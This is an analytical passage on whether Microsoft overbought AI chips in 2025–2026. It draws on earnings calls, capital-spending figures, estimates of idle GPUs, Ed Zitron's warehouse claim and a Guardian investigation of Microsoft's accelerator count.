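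TSMC's A14 process is due to enter volume production in 2028. The company also expects to more than double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, when its first new 3-nanometre fabs are due to start up. SemiAnalysis projects a nationwide power shortfall in the United States by 2027, so a company that could not get enough chips in 2026 may soon have more than it can power.

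## Microsoft's record since 2025, and whether idle chips meant overbuying

The day before Nadella recorded the podcast, Amy Hood told analysts much the same thing. On the earnings call of 29 October 2025, transcribed by Microsoft (2025), she said that for the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for GPUs and CPUs, not of the chips themselves. A quarter earlier, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), she had expected supply constraints to ease during fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026). On the October call, she said she had thought Microsoft was "going to catch up" but now expected the constraints to last at least until the end of that fiscal year.

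### What Microsoft said was short

In January 2026 Karl Keirstead of the bank UBS asked how much capacity was on its way. Hood replied that the company needed power, land and buildings, and would install GPUs and CPUs as soon as the buildings were done (Microsoft, 2026). Her answer matches Nadella's account that buildings, rather than chips, were holding up the work.

The emphasis had moved by April, when Keirstead asked about physical shortages of components and Hood talked mostly about getting processors and storage into place. She also told investors that the company would remain constrained "at least through 2026" (Microsoft, 2026), six months later than the date she had given in October. In July Brent Thill of Jefferies asked whether the constraints were the same as before or Microsoft was just coping better. Hood answered that demand still exceeded supply, and that the company was getting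 more out of its existing chips and plugging in new ones sooner (Microsoft, 2026). She did not say whether chips or places to install them were now scarcer.

On its October 2026 call, Microsoft reported a different problem, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. GPU capacity it had arranged to rent from other companies was late, and some of those contracts had slipped to the first half of 2027. The summary doesn't give a cause, which could be a lack of chips, power or a building.

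The shortage lasted past the dates Microsoft had given for its end, and executives described it more vaguely over time. In the later calls, "capacity" can mean chips, powered buildings or both.

Microsoft meanwhile added nearly a gigawatt of capacity in the last quarter of 2025 and about another in each of the next two. It opened 88 data centres in fiscal 2026, 31 of them in the final quarter, and 24 more in the quarter after that. Nadella said in July that dock-to-live times for new GPUs in the largest regions had fallen by nearly 50 per cent over the year. Finished space becoming easier to find could explain the drop, but so could better installation work. He gave no starting figure, and if the measure starts when a chip reaches the data centre, it leaves out any time the chip spent in a warehouse elsewhere.

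### Where the money went

Another possible sign is the share of capital spending that goes to short-lived assets, Microsoft's term for equipment it replaces within a few years, mainly GPUs and CPUs. A company short of buildings should be spending heavily on them, and can shift more of its spending to equipment once they are finished.

| Earnings call | Capital spending in the quarter | Short-lived share | Finance leases | Azure growth on a year earlier |
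|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $34.9 billion | About half | $11.1 billion | 40% |
| January 2026 | $37.5 billion | About two thirds | $6.7 billion | 39% |
| April 2026 | $31.9 billion | About two thirds | $4.7 billion | 40% |
| July 2026 | $41.0 billion | About two thirds | $5.6 billion | 43% |
| October 2026 | $45.2 billion | About three quarters | $7.4 billion | 48% |

The share rose partly because the same equipment cost more. In April, Hood attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion in spending planned for calendar 2026 to higher component prices, and said they affected short-lived assets more. If memory prices rise, a company can buy the same number of servers and still report a shift in spending towards chips.

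Leases also make Microsoft's spending harder to interpret. Its finance leases are mostly for large data-centre sites, and it records the full value of each lease in the quarter when the lease begins. These leases were very large in October 2025.

A rough correction of the July figures for prices and leases removes most of the rise in the share of spending that went to short-lived assets. These assets made up two thirds of the $41 billion total, or about $27.3 billion. Hood had forecast that higher prices would add some $5 billion that quarter, and subtracting all of it from short-lived spending lowers the share from 67 to 62 per cent. If leases had also stayed at their October 2025 level, the share would have been 54 per cent, not far above the half where it started. Spending on short-lived assets still grew, from about $17.5 billion to $22.3 billion after the price correction.

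The three-quarters share of capital spending that went to short-lived assets, reported in October 2026, is even harder to compare. In July Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, which turns many future finance leases into operating leases. Operating leases don't count as capital spending, so that share rises even if the company buys the same things.

The totals are more informative than the share. Microsoft spent roughly $74 billion on short-lived assets in the three quarters when it added about three gigawatts. At Huang's rate of $40 billion per gigawatt, filling three gigawatts with new AI equipment would cost $120 billion. The comparison is loose because some of that space was for ordinary servers, and some may have been rented with chips already inside. But it does not suggest that Microsoft was buying chips much faster than it was adding space for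 them in 2026.

### How many idle chips are normal

On Nadella's own account, Microsoft had received chips that it couldn't yet house. Whether that was overbuying depends on how many there were, how long they waited and whether anyone wanted to use them. Some would have been waiting anyway:

chips in storage = monthly deliveries × dock-to-live time in months

The formula holds when deliveries are steady and the clock covers the whole wait. With invented numbers:

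| Situation | Monthly deliveries | Dock-to-live time | Chips in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample power, ordinary installation | 30,000 | 2 months | 60,000 |
| Installation twice as fast | 30,000 | 1 month | 30,000 |
| Twice as fast, with twice the deliveries | 60,000 | 1 month | 60,000 |
| Buildings three months late | 30,000 | 5 months | 150,000 |

In the third row, the company has halved its installation time but has as many idle chips as in the first row because it is growing. The number of idle chips alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Only the last row fits Nadella's complaint, and customers could be waiting for all 150,000 of those chips.

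Microsoft spent about $9 billion a month on short-lived assets in the July quarter. If the equipment took two months to go live, about $18 billion of it would be idle at any time, even if Microsoft had made no mistake in buying it.

### Zitron's $200 billion

Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of AI spending, made the largest claim about idle chips. In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) estimated that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs were in warehouses. He compared this with the $374 billion that the big cloud companies and the neoclouds, smaller firms that rent out AI chips, were carrying as "construction in progress". The estimate covers the whole industry, so it doesn't by itself show that Microsoft overbought.

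Construction in progress is an accounting line for assets that a company has acquired but not yet put into service. It can include chips in boxes, but also half-built halls, transformers, cooling equipment, and chips being tested in their racks. GPUs would have to make up 53 per cent of the total to account for $200 billion.

That is a high share, because buildings stay on this line much longer than chips do. Suppose companies spend two thirds of their money on chips that stay on the line for three months, and one third on buildings that take two years to finish. If building costs are spread evenly, the average dollar spent on a building stays on the line for a year. Chips would then make up a third of the total, or about $125 billion. To make up $200 billion of it, they would have to stay on the line for nearly seven months.

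Nvidia's sales lead to a similar estimate. Its data-centre revenue was nearly $108 billion in the quarter reported in November 2026, or about $36 billion a month, so $200 billion is between five and six months of sales. Sales were lower earlier in the year, which would make the wait longer.

Expensive chips could sit idle for half a year if buildings were badly late, though that is a long time. Even if Zitron is right about the amount, it would be stronger evidence that the buyers planned badly than that they overstated demand, since they would have paid for the chips months before earning anything from them.

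### The projects Microsoft stopped

Another criticism is that Microsoft caused its own shortage of buildings. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft had at its peak signed more than 60 per cent of all new data-centre leases by the largest cloud companies, then stopped signing new ones in mid-2024. News coverage in early 2025 focused on two gigawatts of cancelled leases, but these were only non-binding letters of intent. SemiAnalysis thought they mattered less than Microsoft's decision to freeze 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects, due in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft continued work on the land but stopped or delayed the buildings and the orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

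Those are the parts that turn a site into a warm shell. At its 2026 pace, Microsoft would take about four and a half months to build 1.5 gigawatts. At the $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt that Pandey and colleagues estimated for an AI cloud, that capacity could earn $15 billion to $18 billion a year, compared with Azure's revenue of a little over $100 billion in fiscal 2026.

Microsoft later reversed course. SemiAnalysis called the slowdown a "fumble" and said the company was now looking for any capacity it could get soon. This fits Hood's admission that she had expected to catch up. Microsoft seems to have underestimated demand, slowed its building, and then failed to restart quickly enough.

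The freeze can't explain everything, because only some of the 1.5 gigawatts would have been ready by October 2025, and Microsoft added twice that amount over the next three quarters while still reporting a shortage. Microsoft also had reasons to turn some work away, which Nadella explained on the podcast. He told analysts that he felt better the day after each refusal. Building for all of that demand would have left the company with fewer idle chips but more to lose if a large customer failed to pay.

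### The Guardian's count

On 17 August 2026 the Guardian published an investigation titled "Are Microsoft's AI plans being held back by a shortage of chips?", which ServerNews summarised the next day. Internal documents showed about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed, whereas Microsoft had reportedly expected to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The Guardian compared the installed total with estimates based on Microsoft's data-centre capacity.

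| Basis | AI capacity | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Not stated | 2.2 million |
| 1.23 GW for AI in 2024, plus 5 GW added since | 6.23 GW | About 4 million |
| 5 GW of all kinds in 2024, plus 5 GW since, with everything used for AI | 10 GW | About 6.4 million |

Microsoft rejected the estimates as inaccurate and based on wrong assumptions. A spokesperson said it uses many kinds of chips, including its own, but the company did not say which assumption was wrong. It does not publish a count of its GPUs, as eWeek noted, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimates are right.

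The lower estimate deserves more attention than the higher one, which is easy to doubt because Microsoft also runs a large ordinary cloud business. Both work out at about 1.6 kilowatts per accelerator, everything included. The average would have to be 2.8 kilowatts for 6.23 gigawatts to match 2.2 million chips. That is within the range for systems built around Nvidia's new Rubin chips, but high for Microsoft's fleet, where the older H100 is the most common accelerator. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so even doubling that for cooling and other equipment gives only 1.4 kilowatts.

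The five gigawatts added since 2024 are a weaker point, because some of that capacity may not be for AI. When Nadella announced nearly a gigawatt in January, he called it "total capacity", not AI capacity. If only half of the five gigawatts went to AI, the lower estimate would fall to about 2.4 million, close to the documents' count. However, Microsoft has said that the great majority of its recent capital spending is for AI.

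Unfinished buildings could account for some of the gap. In April Nadella said the Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin had come online six weeks early. ServerNews reports that satellite images showed only part of the site working, and that in May Microsoft acknowledged Fairwater was not yet running. The internal documents may also omit some sites linked to OpenAI, in which case the count leaves out the chips there.

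The figures for Blackwell, Nvidia's generation before Rubin, come closest to suggesting that Microsoft had a large stock of idle chips. Nvidia's public statements implied that Microsoft should have about a million, but the documents showed fewer than half that number installed. If all the others were in warehouses, they would be worth at least $40 billion at Huang's prices, or more than five months of Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets in fiscal 2026. Some could well have been waiting for buildings, but it is less likely that all of them were, and the figure of one million is only an inference from Nvidia's statements.

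International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026) also relayed a claim by Microsoft sources that the total number of chips had barely changed in a year. This fits poorly with a simple story of rapid expansion. Computing power may still have grown, though, because Microsoft retires old accelerators as it installs new ones, and each new one does more work.

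The Guardian's headline suggested a shortage of chips, the reverse of what Nadella had described. The count is consistent with either account. If the stated gigawatts were ready for use, Microsoft had empty space with power and needed more chips, but if much of that capacity was still under construction, it needed to finish the sites. Neither case would show that Microsoft had bought more computing than customers wanted.

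### Whether customers were waiting

The best evidence of unmet demand comes from the quarters when Microsoft had more capacity than it expected and sold more than it forecast. A company with a glut would not usually sell more each time it found extra capacity. In April Hood forecast Azure growth of 39 to 40 per cent for the next quarter, and it grew 43 per cent. She credited more efficient use of the chips, earlier delivery of new capacity and a change in how the company charged for GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. She said the extra capacity was "quickly monetized". In October 2026 Azure grew 48 per cent against a forecast of about 45, even though the rented GPUs were late. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reported that capital spending was below the forecast of more than $50 billion.

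Microsoft's choices about who got its chips also caused part of the shortage that outside customers faced. Hood said in January that new GPUs went first to Microsoft's own products, such as the Copilot assistants, then to its researchers, and that Azure got the remainder. If Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, it would have grown by more than 40 per cent instead of 39.

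Microsoft's own use of computing is weaker evidence of demand than a sale, because the company decides how much its products and researchers get. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, doubled from 15 million in January to 30 million in July, but the July figure is about one in 15 of its business subscriptions.

The order book has a similar weakness. By October 2026, business customers had signed for $677 billion of services that Microsoft had not yet delivered, up from $392 billion a year earlier. OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the total in January, and it can meet its commitments only if it raises and earns enough money. Hood said that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying already had contracts covering most of their useful life. Those contracts protect Microsoft if overall demand weakens, but less so if OpenAI can't pay.

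Microsoft's chip rentals are harder to reconcile with overbuying. Parameter describes a deal with the neocloud Nebius for 100,000 Nvidia chips and others with Nscale in Britain and Norway. A company with more chips than it needed would have little reason to rent others. It might rent them if customers were waiting and it couldn't use its own chips until its data centers were finished, since a neocloud supplies both the chips and a powered building to run them in.

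Hood has said that Microsoft can slow its chip orders if demand changes, because chips can be delivered much faster than buildings can be built. On the October 2025 call she went further, saying that the equipment "doesn't come into play until the contracts start happening". The next day, Nadella described having chips in inventory. Both statements can be true if the contracts had started and the buildings were late, but buying chips late evidently did not prevent a mismatch between chips and buildings.

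Microsoft's reported plan for more than 38 gigawatts by 2032 is weaker evidence about present demand. The company would need to add nearly five gigawatts a year to the Guardian's rough total of ten, a little above the 2026 pace. It can also change its plans, as it did when it froze 1.5 gigawatts.
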